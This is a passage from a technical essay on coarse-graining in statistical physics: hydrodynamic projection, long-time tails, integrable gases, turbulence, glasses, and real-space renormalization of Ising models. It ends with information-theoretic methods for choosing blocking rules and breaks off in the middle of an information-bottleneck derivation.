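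Doyon's picture is of a finger touching still water. Near the finger, the molecules rearrange themselves in a complicated way, but a leaf floating far away hardly moves until the surface wave arrives. In the chain, let $a$ be a disturbance at one place and $b$ a measurement at another. He proved that at large distances and long times, which grow in proportion to each other, the correlation $S$ between them satisfies

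$$S_{a,b} = S_{Pa,\,Pb}.$$

Only the parts of $a$ and $b$ that the conserved quantities can express make a difference.

$P$ has the same form as Mori's projection, but here the dynamics determine the variables. This is much stronger evidence that a summary is forced than the Mori-Zwanzig equation, which exists for both good and bad variables. Anyone predicting the distant effects of small disturbances in such a chain would need the same conserved quantities, up to a relabelling.

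But the theorem does not limit how many there are. Physicists expect a typical chain to have only a few, and Doyon calls proving that the number is finite an important open problem. *Application of the theory of C\*-algebras to the emergence of hydrodynamics* (2026), a thesis, extends the theorem to higher dimensions but does not prove that chaotic systems have only the familiar ones. Like Shalizi and Moore's theorem about causal states, the theorem guarantees that the summary is unique but not that it is short.

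### Long-time tails

Using a fixed viscosity assumes that the memory kernel fades quickly, which is not quite true even in a simple fluid. Around 1970, Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated hard discs and spheres and measured how long a particle's velocity stays correlated with its starting value. The correlation fell as $1/t$ in two dimensions and $1/t^{3/2}$ in three, far more slowly than the exponential decay physicists had expected. These slow decays are called long-time tails.

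Conservation of momentum causes them. A moving particle pushes the fluid in front of it, and some of that fluid swirls round and pushes the particle from behind. The swirl slows only as its momentum spreads through the fluid. After a time $t$ it is about $\sqrt{\nu t}$ wide, so in $d$ dimensions the velocity at its centre falls as $1/t^{d/2}$.

The memory kernel that determines the viscosity has a similar tail. In three dimensions its integral is finite, but the part beyond time $t$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$. In two dimensions the integral grows without limit as $\log t$, so no fixed viscosity is exactly right. The mass, momentum and energy densities are still the variables to use, but the equation without memory is an approximation whose error depends on the time window and, in two dimensions, on the size of the system.

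te Vrugt describes a further puzzle, from a 2021 simulation by Tóth of a closed system of many particles. The system did settle down, but not in the diffusive way that produces decay at a rate proportional to $k^2$. Experiments on fluids do show diffusive relaxation. The simulation may have left out some terms, or diffusive relaxation may occur only in systems that are not perfectly isolated, and te Vrugt regards the question as open.

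### Integrable gases

In a tube so narrow that the gas molecules cannot pass one another, two molecules that collide swap velocities, as equal balls do in a head-on collision. Collisions therefore change which molecule has which velocity, but not how many molecules have each velocity. Physicists call a system integrable if it has about as many independent conserved quantities as particles.

Density, momentum and energy are not enough to predict what an integrable gas will do. Suppose two small clumps of tiny balls each sit in the middle of a long, empty tube. In one clump, half the balls move right at speed $v$ and the other half move left at the same speed. In the other, the velocities follow a bell curve. Both clumps start with the same density, momentum and energy. After a time $t$, the first has split into two clumps, each a distance $vt$ from the middle, with nothing between them. The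 second has spread into a single broad hump that is densest in the middle.

Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss built a gas of nearly this kind for *A Quantum Newton's Cradle* (2006). They confined rubidium atoms in narrow tubes of laser light, with 40 to 250 atoms in each tube, and used laser pulses to start the atoms moving in both directions at once. The atoms swung back and forth and met in the middle, rather like the balls of a Newton's cradle. After thousands of collisions, they had still not noticeably approached equilibrium, which an ordinary gas reaches after a few collisions per molecule.

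In 2016, two groups of physicists, one of which included Doyon, found the fluid equations that such systems obey on large scales. Their theory, generalized hydrodynamics, replaces the usual three numbers at each place in the tube with a whole curve, $\rho(x, v, t)$, which gives the density of particles at each velocity. For rods of length $a$ that slide along a line and collide, the curve follows

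$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(v_{\text{eff}}\,\rho\right) = 0, \qquad v_{\text{eff}} = \frac{v - a n w}{1 - a n},$$

where $n$ is the total density and $w$ the average velocity. When two rods swap velocities, each velocity jumps ahead by the length of a rod, so it travels through the gas faster than the rods themselves. If the rods fill half the tube and have no overall motion, $v_{\text{eff}}$ is $2v$.

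The curve is closed, so the dynamics of an integrable gas do force a summary for large-scale predictions, though a much longer one than for air. Doyon's theorem covers both cases, because the space of conserved quantities in an integrable chain has infinitely many dimensions. He notes that many derivations of fluid equations, including the pioneering ones by projection, start by assuming that only the conservation of mass, momentum and energy matters. A physicist who assumed this about an integrable gas would still get an exact Mori-Zwanzig equation, but its memory would not fade, and checking closure would reveal the mistake.

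No real gas is perfectly integrable, so the variables needed to forecast its behavior also depend on how far ahead one is forecasting. If small imperfections take an hour to reshuffle the velocities, forecasting the next few seconds requires the whole velocity distribution, while forecasting tomorrow's state requires only density, momentum and energy.

### Turbulence

The velocity, density and temperature of a turbulent fluid give a closed description of its molecules, just as they do in calm air. Closure becomes difficult when the description is reduced further to only the large eddies.

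In a turbulent flow, eddies of every size affect one another. In Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, eddies of size $\ell$ have typical speeds proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$, so they turn over in a time proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. An eddy half as wide as another therefore takes 63 per cent as long to turn over. This ratio is the same at every size the theory covers, so no gap in turnover time separates slow eddies from fast ones.

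Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow is usually impossible. The range of eddy sizes depends on the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly a flow's inertia outweighs its viscosity. At a Reynolds number of one million, which is modest for an aircraft, the smallest eddies are about 30,000 times smaller than the largest, so a simulation needs around $3 \times 10^{13}$ grid points. Engineers instead use large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large eddies and estimates the effect of the small ones with a simpler model. Halving the grid spacing takes about sixteen times as much computing, because there are eight times as many points and twice as many time steps. The cut-off between large and small eddies therefore depends on how much computing power the engineers have.

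Engineers can apply Mori-Zwanzig projection to turbulence by treating the Navier-Stokes equations as if they were the microscopic law and projecting onto the small wavenumbers, which correspond to the large eddies. The memory terms then describe how eddies smaller than the cut-off affect the large ones.

Te Vrugt argues against Robertson that limited resolution can justify a coarse-graining, and his main example is large-eddy simulation. The equations for the large eddies are not closed, but people need these simulations to design aeroplanes and wind farms. He concludes that the justification for coarse-graining has to be judged case by case.

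He accepts that the irreversible behaviour of a gas is emergent, but he calls it a technical error when a large-eddy simulation predicts the wrong rate of energy transfer between eddies of different sizes. An engineer can look for such errors by moving the cut-off, because a prediction that changes with the cut-off is partly an artefact of it.

Turbulence may still have a forced summary, because some questions about a flow, such as the average drag on a wing, may need much less detail than others, such as where each eddy will be. The best variables may also be something other than large eddies. Shalizi and Moore suggest vortex lines, the thin threads around which a turbulent fluid spins. They show that local causal states generally follow a type of probability distribution called a Gibbs distribution, and vortex lines follow one too. This is only a hint that vortex lines are causal states,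 since other variables can also have a Gibbs distribution.

### Glasses and spin glasses

Silicate glass shatters under a sudden blow but effectively flows like a liquid under a stress that lasts long enough. Shalizi and Moore use this as a simple example of a material with many timescales, then turn to spin glasses, which are easier to analyse. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of spins have less energy when they point in the same direction and others when they point in opposite directions. Its response to an oscillating magnetic field changes with the field's frequency over sixteen orders of magnitude, which is about the ratio of 300 million years to one second.

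The cause is frustration, which means that no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. If three spins can each point only up or down, and every pair has less energy when its spins are opposite, at least one pair must still point the same way. A large sample has a vast number of arrangements that are stable against small changes, called local minima, with energy barriers of many heights between them. Crossing a barrier of height $E$ takes a typical time

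$$t = t_0\,e^{E/kT},$$

where $t_0$ is a microscopic time, $k$ is now Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. Because of the exponential, barriers whose heights span a range of just $37kT$ produce times that span sixteen orders of magnitude.

If $t_0$ is $10^{-12}$ seconds, the sample can cross barriers up to about $28kT$ high in a one-second experiment and about $45kT$ in a year-long one. Higher barriers are effectively infinite. Because there are barriers of every height in between, each extension of the experiment lets the sample reach a few more minima, and at no point have all the fast processes finished while all the slow ones are still frozen. The summary therefore keeps changing as the observation time gets longer.

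In ordinary glasses, the variables that work for fluids no longer obey closed equations. When a liquid cools without crystallizing, its particles can become trapped in cages formed by their neighbours. Physicists model this with mode-coupling theory, which, as te Vrugt explains, projects onto the density and its current. The theory approximates the memory kernel using products of density ripples. Mori's projection discards these products as detail, but if the ripples are slow, their products are likely to be slow too, and the memory lasts.

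A standard simplified version of the theory shows how abruptly this can happen. Let $f$ be the fraction of a density ripple that never decays, and let $g$ measure the strength of the coupling between ripples. Then

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = g f^2.$$

If $g$ is below 4, the only solution is $f = 0$, so every ripple eventually disappears. At $g = 4$, $f$ jumps to one half. The investigator has kept the same variables throughout, but on one side of the jump the liquid reaches equilibrium and on the other it never does. (In real glasses the change is less sharp, because particles occasionally escape from their cages.)

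Shalizi and Moore call disordered materials an "apparent counterexample" to their claim that the right macrovariables can replace a system's history. To handle these materials, they propose recording the probability that the material occupies each local minimum it can reach in the time available. Probability gradually leaks from the initial minimum into others. The present distribution over the minima is enough to predict how the distribution will change, without its past, so the description is closed.

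The drawback is the number of variables, which they describe, in a borrowed phrase, as "a macroscopic number of macroscopic degrees of freedom". Suppose 1,000 spins form 100 groups, and each group has two stable arrangements. If the groups do not affect one another, 100 probabilities are enough. If the groups do interact, the description may need a probability for every combination, of which there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Even without interactions, the number of probabilities grows in proportion to the size of the sample. The probabilities also describe a large collection of samples prepared in the same way, whereas a single sample is in one minimum at a time.

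By Shalizi and Moore's theorem, a glass still has a unique coarsest summary for a stated observable and observation time. But abstractability, the claim in Wentworth's hypothesis that this summary will be short, fails. Narrower questions may have shorter answers. For example, a machine-learned quantity called softness helps predict which particles in a glass are likely to move next.

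## Using renormalization to find which details survive at large scales

Renormalization concerns how the description of a system changes from small scales to large ones, whereas closure and timescale gaps concern how the system changes over time. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the spins of a magnet into blocks, and Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation a few years later. Renormalization explains why materials made of different molecules can obey the same large-scale laws, so it is a natural place to look for summaries that the physics forces.

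### A renormalization step

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Each site on a grid has a spin $s$, which is $+1$ if it points up and $-1$ if it points down, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to $e^{-H}$, where the Hamiltonian $H$ is the arrangement's energy divided by $kT$. In the simplest version,

$$H = -K\sum s_i s_j,$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $K$ is the coupling between them. Heating the magnet lowers $K$.

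A renormalization step has four parts:

1. Group the spins into blocks, and use a blocking rule to give each block one new spin. The rule might take a majority vote, or it might keep one spin and drop the others, which physicists call decimation.
2. For each arrangement of the new spins, add up the probabilities of all the detailed arrangements that produce it.
3. Rescale distances so that neighbouring blocks are one unit apart.
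4. Find the Hamiltonian that gives the new spins these probabilities, and read off its couplings.

For a chain of spins, one can do all this exactly. Suppose we remove every second spin. The removed spin $s_2$ sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$, and summing over its two values gives

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm 1} e^{K s_2 (s_1 + s_3)} = 2\cosh\bigl(K(s_1+s_3)\bigr).$$

This is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between them would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$, so $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. An equivalent formula is

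$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Repeating the step from $K = 1$ reduces the coupling to 0.663, then 0.350, 0.114 and 0.013. A stronger initial coupling also falls toward zero but takes more steps, because each step lowers a large $K$ by only about 0.35.

The formula makes sense because the correlation between two spins $r$ sites apart, meaning the average of their product, is $(\tanh K)^r$. Spins that were two sites apart become neighbours, so the new correlation between neighbours has to be the square of the old one. At $K = 1$, the correlation is 0.76 between neighbours and 0.013 between spins sixteen sites apart.

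A fixed point is a set of couplings that the renormalization step leaves unchanged. The chain has only two, $K = 0$ and $K = \infty$, and every finite coupling flows to zero. So at any temperature above absolute zero, the chain looks like a collection of independent spins at large enough scales.

### The critical point in two dimensions

On a square grid, we can remove every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours, and summing over its values couples all four to one another. If $K$ starts at 0.441, the new Hamiltonian has a coupling of 0.275 between nearest neighbours, 0.137 between diagonal neighbours, and $-0.036$ for the product of the four spins around each removed site. Further steps add couplings over longer distances. We therefore have to track infinitely many couplings or approximate by ignoring most of them.

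The value 0.441 is the critical coupling of the two-dimensional model, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sqrt 2)$. Below it, correlations die out over a finite distance, and repeated blocking leads to independent spins, as in the chain. Above it, most spins in a large magnet point the same way, and blocking strengthens this alignment. At the critical coupling, patches of aligned spins occur at every size, and the correlation between spins $r$ sites apart falls only as $r^{-1/4}$. Zooming out then leaves the pattern's statistics unchanged, and under a suitable blocking rule the couplings approach a third fixed point, which is neither zero nor infinite.

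Near this fixed point, one can combine the couplings into variables $u$ that each change by a constant factor. If a step makes the blocks $b$ times as long as the old spacing, then

$$u' = b^{y}u.$$

A variable is relevant if $y$ is positive, because its effect grows with scale, and irrelevant if $y$ is negative. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the two relevant variables are the distance from the critical temperature, with $y = 1$, and the magnetic field, with $y = 15/8$. After ten steps with $b = 2$, a small departure from the critical temperature has grown about a thousandfold and a weak magnetic field about 440,000-fold. An irrelevant variable with $y = -2$ has shrunk by a factor of about a million.

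This explains universality. Magnets that differ only in irrelevant variables approach the same fixed point, so they have the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities such as correlations behave at and near the critical point. Some systems that are not magnets also share these exponents. The Ising model also describes density fluctuations where the distinction between a liquid and its vapour disappears, and composition fluctuations where two liquids are about to separate. The exponents depend on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins, so a thin film and a solid block of the same material can have different exponents.

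Irrelevant variables still help determine some quantities, such as the critical temperature, which varies from one material to another. They can also matter at other temperatures. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) discusses magnets whose spins can turn like compass needles but slightly prefer a few evenly spaced directions. If there are six such directions, for example, the preference is irrelevant at the critical temperature of a three-dimensional magnet. But below that temperature, it suppresses the magnet's Goldstone modes, which are slow rotations of the spins, and changes how the magnet responds to a field.

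### What coarse observations can detect

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses the Fisher information matrix to calculate how well an observer who sees only coarse data could infer the microscopic parameters of two models. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much a small change in that combination alters the probabilities of what the observer sees. The amount of data needed to estimate a combination to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

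The first model describes diffusion. Particles start at one site on a line, and at each time step they stay put or hop up to three sites left or right. Seven parameters give the rates of the seven possible moves. After one step, the density at each site equals one of the parameters, so the observer can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, the density has blurred into a bell curve, and some combinations of the parameters are far easier to measure than others. The table gives the late-time behaviour when there is no overall drift.

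| What the combination changes | Eigenvalue varies as | Data needed after waiting 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | $t^{3/2}$ | 1,000 times less |
| Drift | $t^{1/2}$ | 10 times less |
| Diffusion constant | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10 times more |
| Skew of the density | $t^{-3/2}$ | 1,000 times more |
| Kurtosis (weight of the tails) | $t^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 times more |

The diffusion equation has terms for particle creation, drift and diffusion, but none for skew or kurtosis, because random hopping always produces some diffusion, which hides the finer features at late times. Machta and colleagues point out that describing how particles diffuse through water doesn't require knowing the bond angle of a water molecule, which nobody could work out by watching the particles.

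The second model is an Ising magnet on a 64 by 64 grid at its critical point. Its 13 parameters are a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. For an observer who sees every spin, the two easiest parameter combinations to measure are the field and the distance from the critical temperature. The other eleven are harder to measure, all to about the same degree. At this level of detail, the ordinary Ising model, which has a single coupling, describes even a real magnet poorly.

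Machta and colleagues then hid half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the rest, and so on, while still generating the arrangements from the full model. The two largest eigenvalues hardly changed. The others shrank at rates that matched the renormalization exponents $y = 0$, $-2$ and $-4$, which correspond to factors of 2, 8 and 32 per halving. After four halvings, with one spin in sixteen visible, the total reductions are factors of 16, about 4,000 and about a million. Combinations of couplings that were easy to measure have become practically undetectable, while the two relevant ones remain easy to measure.

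In these calculations, "irrelevant" becomes a statement about evidence, which makes universality easier to apply to agents. Two agents with coarse instruments could start with different microscopic models of a magnet and never find data that distinguish them. But this result depends on the instruments. Models of cell signalling and radioactive decay show a similar hierarchy of parameters, yet Machta and colleagues expect no such hierarchy when an experiment measures the parameters one at a time. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the dependence explicit by stating that there is no natural measure of distance between sets of parameter values until someone specifies the observations.

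### Parameters and states

Renormalization shows which parameters of a model matter at large scales, but a parameter such as $K$ has the same value for every arrangement of the spins. To predict what a particular magnet will look like elsewhere, an agent also needs a macrovariable calculated from that magnet's present arrangement, and the list of relevant parameters does not supply one.

Suppose an agent can see every spin in the left half of a long Ising chain and wants to predict a spin in the right half. The last spin on the left contains all the useful information, because the others can affect the right half only through it. If $K = 1$ and the agent instead records the majority of the last three spins, the correlation between its record and the spin it wants to predict is only 79 per cent of what the last spin would give. Suppose an investigator then renormalizes the chain in blocks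 of three, either by majority vote or by keeping the last spin in each block. Distant blocks become independent under both rules, so the investigator finds the same large-scale behaviour either way and cannot tell from it that the last spin is the better predictor.

Renormalization uses a function of the microstate, the blocking rule, but the investigator chooses this rule before the calculation begins, and the calculation then produces the couplings.

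Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, draw the same distinction for neural networks. They use "parameter-space compression" for networks with different parameters arriving at the same representation, and "state-space compression" for a representation predicting its own future better than the network's individual units do. Their networks had 500 units with fixed random connections and a small trainable layer that reduced the units' activity to ten numbers. The task was to predict the next input from a chaotic system.

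Parameter-space compression came first, reaching half of its total change after about 8 passes through the training data. State-space compression dipped and then took about 40 passes to make half of its recovery. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, parameter-space compression still rose part of the way, but state-space compression never recovered. Their measure of state-space compression was negative throughout, so only its changes mean much. At least in this small system, a representation could become less sensitive to the underlying parameters without becoming any better at predicting its own future.

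### What depends on the blocking rule

Critical exponents and the critical temperature describe the original system, so they can't depend on the blocking rule. An experimenter can measure how correlations fall with distance, or how far they extend near the critical temperature, without grouping anything into blocks. If a rule leads to the wrong exponents, it has discarded information that matters at large scales.

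In *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps*, Akamatsu and Kawashima (2024) simulated the two-dimensional Ising model and two related models, one with three possible spin states and one with four. They generated arrangements of spins at the critical point on grids of up to 4,096 by 4,096 sites, then repeatedly replaced each 2 by 2 block with one spin.

The correlations settled onto a fixed curve under the majority rule but kept shrinking under decimation. Each decimation step doubles the spacing between the kept spins, so in the Ising model the correlation at a given rescaled distance falls by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 16 per cent. Repeated decimation therefore makes a critical magnet look like independent spins, unless one corrects for the shrinkage using an exponent that the calculation was supposed to find. Both rules gave the right exponent for the correlations between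 spins. For the correlations between local energies, estimates moved slowly towards the right exponent under the majority rule but not under decimation.

Akamatsu and Kawashima also tried rules between majority rule and decimation, in which one spin in the block has more votes than each of the others. For the Ising model, these rules behaved like majority rule when the other three spins together had more votes than the favoured one, and like decimation otherwise. Choosing the new spin at random, with odds proportional to the votes, also behaved like decimation, because isolated minority spins sometimes survived and came to represent whole regions. Comparing the votes in this way failed to predict the behaviour for 4 by 4 blocks, so it is not a general criterion.

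The rules that worked produced slightly different final correlation curves, and Akamatsu and Kawashima conjecture that the curve always depends on the rule as well as the model. The investigator's choice of rule therefore partly determines where the fixed point lies in the space of couplings and what the new spins mean. Two agents could describe the magnet with different variables and still agree on every critical exponent.

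A rule can also be entirely wrong for a material. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so a perfectly ordered arrangement looks like a checkerboard. Every 2 by 2 block then has two spins up and two down, and averaging over the blocks erases the order completely. Flipping every second spin before averaging would preserve it, but the investigator has to know to do this. van Enter and colleagues quote the physicist Michael Fisher's remark that "there is not just one renormalization group", and that a good one must suit the problem. (Some physicists now choose the rule by how much the new spins reveal about distant regions.)

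### When the new spins have no Hamiltonian

The fourth part of a renormalization step assumes that a Hamiltonian exists for the new spins. On a finite grid one always does, because it can be found by taking the logarithm of each arrangement's probability. But phase transitions are sharp only on an infinite grid, and van Enter and colleagues proved that several standard rules fail there after a single step. The new spins still have well-defined probabilities, but no well-behaved Hamiltonian produces them. In a well-behaved Hamiltonian, the couplings can have any range and involve any number of spins, as long as the total strength of those affecting any one spin is finite. Mathematicians call distributions without such a Hamiltonian non-Gibbsian.

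The theorems in the table all start from an Ising model with couplings between nearest neighbours.

| Blocking rule | Dimensions | Magnetic field | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every second spin in each direction | 2 | Zero | Below 58% of critical |
| Keep every second spin in each direction | 3 | Zero | Below about half of critical |
| Keep every $b$th spin in each direction, for any $b \geq 2$ | 2 or more | Zero, or weak in 3 or more dimensions | Low enough |
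| Majority vote with random errors (the Kadanoff transformation) | 2 or more | Zero, or weak in 3 or more dimensions | Low enough |
| Majority vote in blocks of 7 by 7, 41 by 41, 239 by 239 and so on | 2 | Zero | Low enough |
| Average over blocks with sides of even length | 2 or more | Any | Low enough |

The result for random errors holds even for blocks of one spin. If an instrument misreads each spin of a cold enough magnet with some small fixed probability, its readings have no well-behaved Hamiltonian.

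The first row shows how the failure happens. Suppose the kept spins form a checkerboard of ups and downs. Each removed spin is next to either two kept spins that cancel or none, so the removed spins behave like a magnet with no outside influence. Summing over the removed spins that have only two removed neighbours, using the formula from the chain, leaves an ordinary square Ising model with coupling $K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$. If $K$ is above 0.764, $K'$ is above the critical value of 0.441, and the removed spins can settle into a mostly-up or mostly-down state.

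Kept spins beyond the edge of the checkerboard can determine which state the removed spins are in. The removed spins carry that influence to the centre, where it changes the odds for a kept spin, however large the checkerboard is. With a well-behaved Hamiltonian, fixing all the spins out to a great distance would leave anything farther away with almost no effect on the centre.

Later work found more failures. Kennedy's *Majority Rule at Low Temperatures on the Square and Triangular Lattices* proved that the majority rule also fails at low temperatures for 2 by 2 blocks on the square grid. *Pathological Behavior of Renormalization-Group Maps at High Fields* (van Enter, Fernández and Kotecký, 1994) showed that it fails at low temperatures in strong magnetic fields for blocks with odd sides of five or more, even though the original magnet is then far from any transition. The same paper showed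 that decimation can fail above the transition temperature in models whose spins have many possible states.

These theorems undermine the assumption that blocking a system always yields new couplings. They also undermine the usual renormalization account of abrupt transitions, such as a cold magnet reversing its direction when the field does. They are a much weaker objection to universality, because in two and three dimensions the results in the table apply well below the critical temperature. At the critical coupling in two dimensions, the removed spins in the checkerboard argument have a coupling of only 0.173, which is too weak to produce two states. Van Enter and colleagues also proved that the new Hamiltonian is unique whenever it exists, and that it changes continuously with the old one.

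The critical point itself is only partly settled. *Renormalization group maps for Ising models in lattice gas variables* (2009) reports that mathematicians have proved the first step works there for a few particular grids and rules, and have constructed other rules for which it fails. *Absence of renormalization group pathologies in some critical Dyson-Ising ferromagnets* (Kennedy, 2020) proves that the first step works for both decimation and the majority rule in a chain with weak long-range couplings, including at critical points. Later steps are harder because they start from a more complicated Hamiltonian. Van Enter and colleagues suspect that in four or more dimensions there may be problems at the critical point too.

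An agent that records block spins can still make forecasts without a Hamiltonian, since the probabilities exist. But it may be unable to predict one block from its surroundings while ignoring everything far away, much as a poor choice of macrovariables leaves memory effects that never decay. The arrangements that cause this are extremely unusual. Kennedy notes that in many of the known examples the arrangements, such as the checkerboard, would never be seen at low temperatures. If "forced" allows a small error and concerns only typical states, a summary could pass the test even without an exact Hamiltonian.

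Dropping Hamiltonians would avoid the problem but lose part of the theory. The exponent for how correlations fall with distance at the critical point depends only on the probabilities, but the exponent for how far correlations extend as the magnet approaches its critical temperature also requires the temperature, which enters through the Hamiltonian. Van Enter and colleagues suggest looking for better variables. They point out that most rigorous successes of renormalization have used variables other than blocks of spins, such as the boundaries between regions of opposite spin.

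Another approach stores the local probability weights in arrays of numbers called tensors and coarse-grains those. Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025), in *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance*, proved that tensors close enough to the fixed point for independent spins converge to it under repeated coarse-graining, and used this to obtain explicit bounds on the high-temperature phase of the two-dimensional Ising model. They present this as a step towards rigorously constructing the critical fixed points.

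## Choosing the blocking rule by what it says about distant regions

Averaging over 2 by 2 blocks preserves the order in an ordinary magnet but erases it in an antiferromagnet, so anyone who picks a blocking rule by intuition must already know something about the answer. Since 2017, some physicists have let a computer search for the rule instead. The computer tries many ways of summarising a block and keeps the one that gives the most information about the system beyond the block's immediate surroundings. If the search always found a single best rule, up to relabelling, the blocking rule would no longer be a free choice.

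### Measuring shared information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(h;E) = \sum_{h,e} p(h,e)\,\log_2\frac{p(h,e)}{p(h)\,p(e)}.$$

Here $h$ is the new variable for a block, $E$ is the distant region, and $p(h,e)$ is the probability that the new variable has value $h$ while the distant region has arrangement $e$. If the two are independent, the mutual information is zero.

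In the Ising chain with $K = 1$, neighbouring spins share 0.47 bits, while spins sixteen sites apart share about 0.0001 bits. When correlations are weak, the shared information is proportional to the square of the correlation.

Relabelling a variable doesn't change its mutual information with anything else. Flipping every second spin is a relabelling that turns an antiferromagnet on a square grid into an ordinary magnet. A search that finds a good rule for one will therefore find the corresponding rule for the other, and the investigator no longer has to know about the flip.

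Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed choosing the new variable that shares the most information with the block's environment. They separated the block from the environment by a buffer, a strip of spins that the calculation ignores. Without a buffer, the search would favor variables that track small details affecting only neighboring spins.

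### What the search recovered

Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their program sample arrangements of spins but not the Hamiltonian. Two neural networks learned the probabilities of the arrangements. A third then adjusted how strongly the new variable depended on each spin in the block, to increase the variable's mutual information with the environment.

For 2 by 2 blocks of the two-dimensional Ising model, the third network gave all four spins equal weight, which is the majority rule. For 6 by 6 blocks, it relied mainly on the spins around the edge. This makes sense because the inner spins can affect the outside only through the edge.

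Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the learned rule up to four times in succession to magnets of 128 by 128 spins. Magnets on either side of the critical temperature moved further away from it, as they should under repeated blocking. Koch-Janusz and Ringel used this movement to locate the critical temperature to within 1 per cent. They estimated the exponent for how far correlations extend near that temperature as $1.0 \pm 0.15$, and the exact value is 1. The margin of error is wide, but the program found the blocking rule without being given it.

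A harder test was the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. Physicists already knew from a mathematical mapping that the model's large-scale variables look nothing like dominoes and behave like the components of an electric field. The network was given blocks of 8 by 8 sites and two new variables. After training, one variable responded to the vertical field and the other to the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. Koch-Janusz and Ringel had also added pairs of tightly linked spins that were independent of the dominoes and of each other. These pairs formed a conspicuous pattern, but neither variable responded to them.

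They also trained a standard network of the same type to reproduce the domino arrangements, and it learned completely different features. The best variables for imitating the data were therefore not the best ones for predicting distant regions.

### Keeping interactions short

Blocking often produces couplings between distant blocks, which make the new Hamiltonian hard to use. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, proved that a rule can avoid these couplings if it retains all the information that a block has about its environment.

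For a chain, they start with blocks large enough that each interacts only with its neighbours. They show that if the new variable $h$ for a block satisfies $I(h;E) = I(V;E)$, where $V$ is the block's full arrangement, then once $h$ is known, the new variables beyond the buffer on the left are independent of those beyond the buffer on the right. A direct coupling across the block would generally destroy this independence, so the new Hamiltonian still couples only neighbours. In two or more dimensions, the argument is similar but fixes a whole line or plane of new variables that cuts the system in two. The result resembles closure, with the two sides of a block in place of the past and the future.

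A rule that replaces each block with one spin can rarely meet this condition, because a spin holds at most one bit. In an Ising chain with $K = 0.1$, blocks of two spins, and a buffer of one spin on each side, the left spin is more informative about the left environment and the right spin about the right. Keeping either one retains about half of the block's information. Majority rule, with ties settled by coin toss, retains only about 30 per cent, because for two spins it amounts to keeping one at random without recording which.

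Keeping every second spin still gives a chain with couplings only between neighbours, so retaining all the information is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also doesn't establish that retaining more information always shortens the range of the couplings. Lenggenhager and colleagues checked this for the chain by calculating the new Hamiltonian for a family of rules. As long as the new spin depended strongly on the old ones, the rules that retained the most information made the unwanted couplings vanish.

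On a two-dimensional grid, the majority rule does better than decimation. Lenggenhager and colleagues showed why with a small model in which four spins interact with the same environment. Each spin is a noisy indicator of that environment, so combining the spins reduces the noise. In a chain, the two ends of a block face separate environments, so combining the end spins mixes two different signals. The best blocking rule therefore depends on the system, which agrees with Akamatsu and Kawashima's finding that decimation fails for critical magnets in two dimensions.

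### Why magnetization comes first

These examples don't explain why information about distant regions should pick out the relevant variables of renormalization. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, derived the connection using the information bottleneck, a general method of compression. The method looks for the encoder, a possibly random rule for assigning $h$ to each arrangement of the block, that minimises

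$$I(V;h) - \beta\, I(h;E).$$

The first term measures how much detail $h$ records about the block, and the second rewards information about the environment. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the block are worth recording to gain one bit about the environment. If $\beta$ is small, the best encoder assigns $h$ at random, independently of the block. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's search corresponds to a very large $\beta$ with a fixed number of possible values for $h$.

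Gordon and colleagues considered a magnet wrapped into a long cylinder with a circumference of $L$ sites. The block is one section of the cylinder and the environment is another, with a buffer of $B$ rows between them. The system's transfer matrix contains a weight for each pair of arrangements that two neighbouring rows can have. Crossing the buffer means multiplying by this matrix $B$ times.

Let the eigenvalues of the matrix be $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and so on, from largest to smallest. With each row, the influence associated with $\lambda_i$ shrinks by a factor of $\lambda_i/\lambda_0$, much as the fast processes in a Markov chain die out with each step. After a long buffer, only the influence associated with $\lambda_1$ is still noticeable, and the probability of a block arrangement $v$ given an environment $e$ is

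$$P(v|e) \approx P(v)\,(1 + \varepsilon\, r_v r_e), \qquad \varepsilon = (\lambda_1/\lambda_0)^B.$$

The number $r_v$ depends only on the row at the edge of the block, and $r_e$ depends only on the facing row of the environment. The environment is therefore related to the block only through $r_v$. Putting this into the equation for the best encoder gives

$$P(h|v) \propto P(h)\,\exp\!\left(\beta\varepsilon^2\, r_v\, \bar r_h\right),$$

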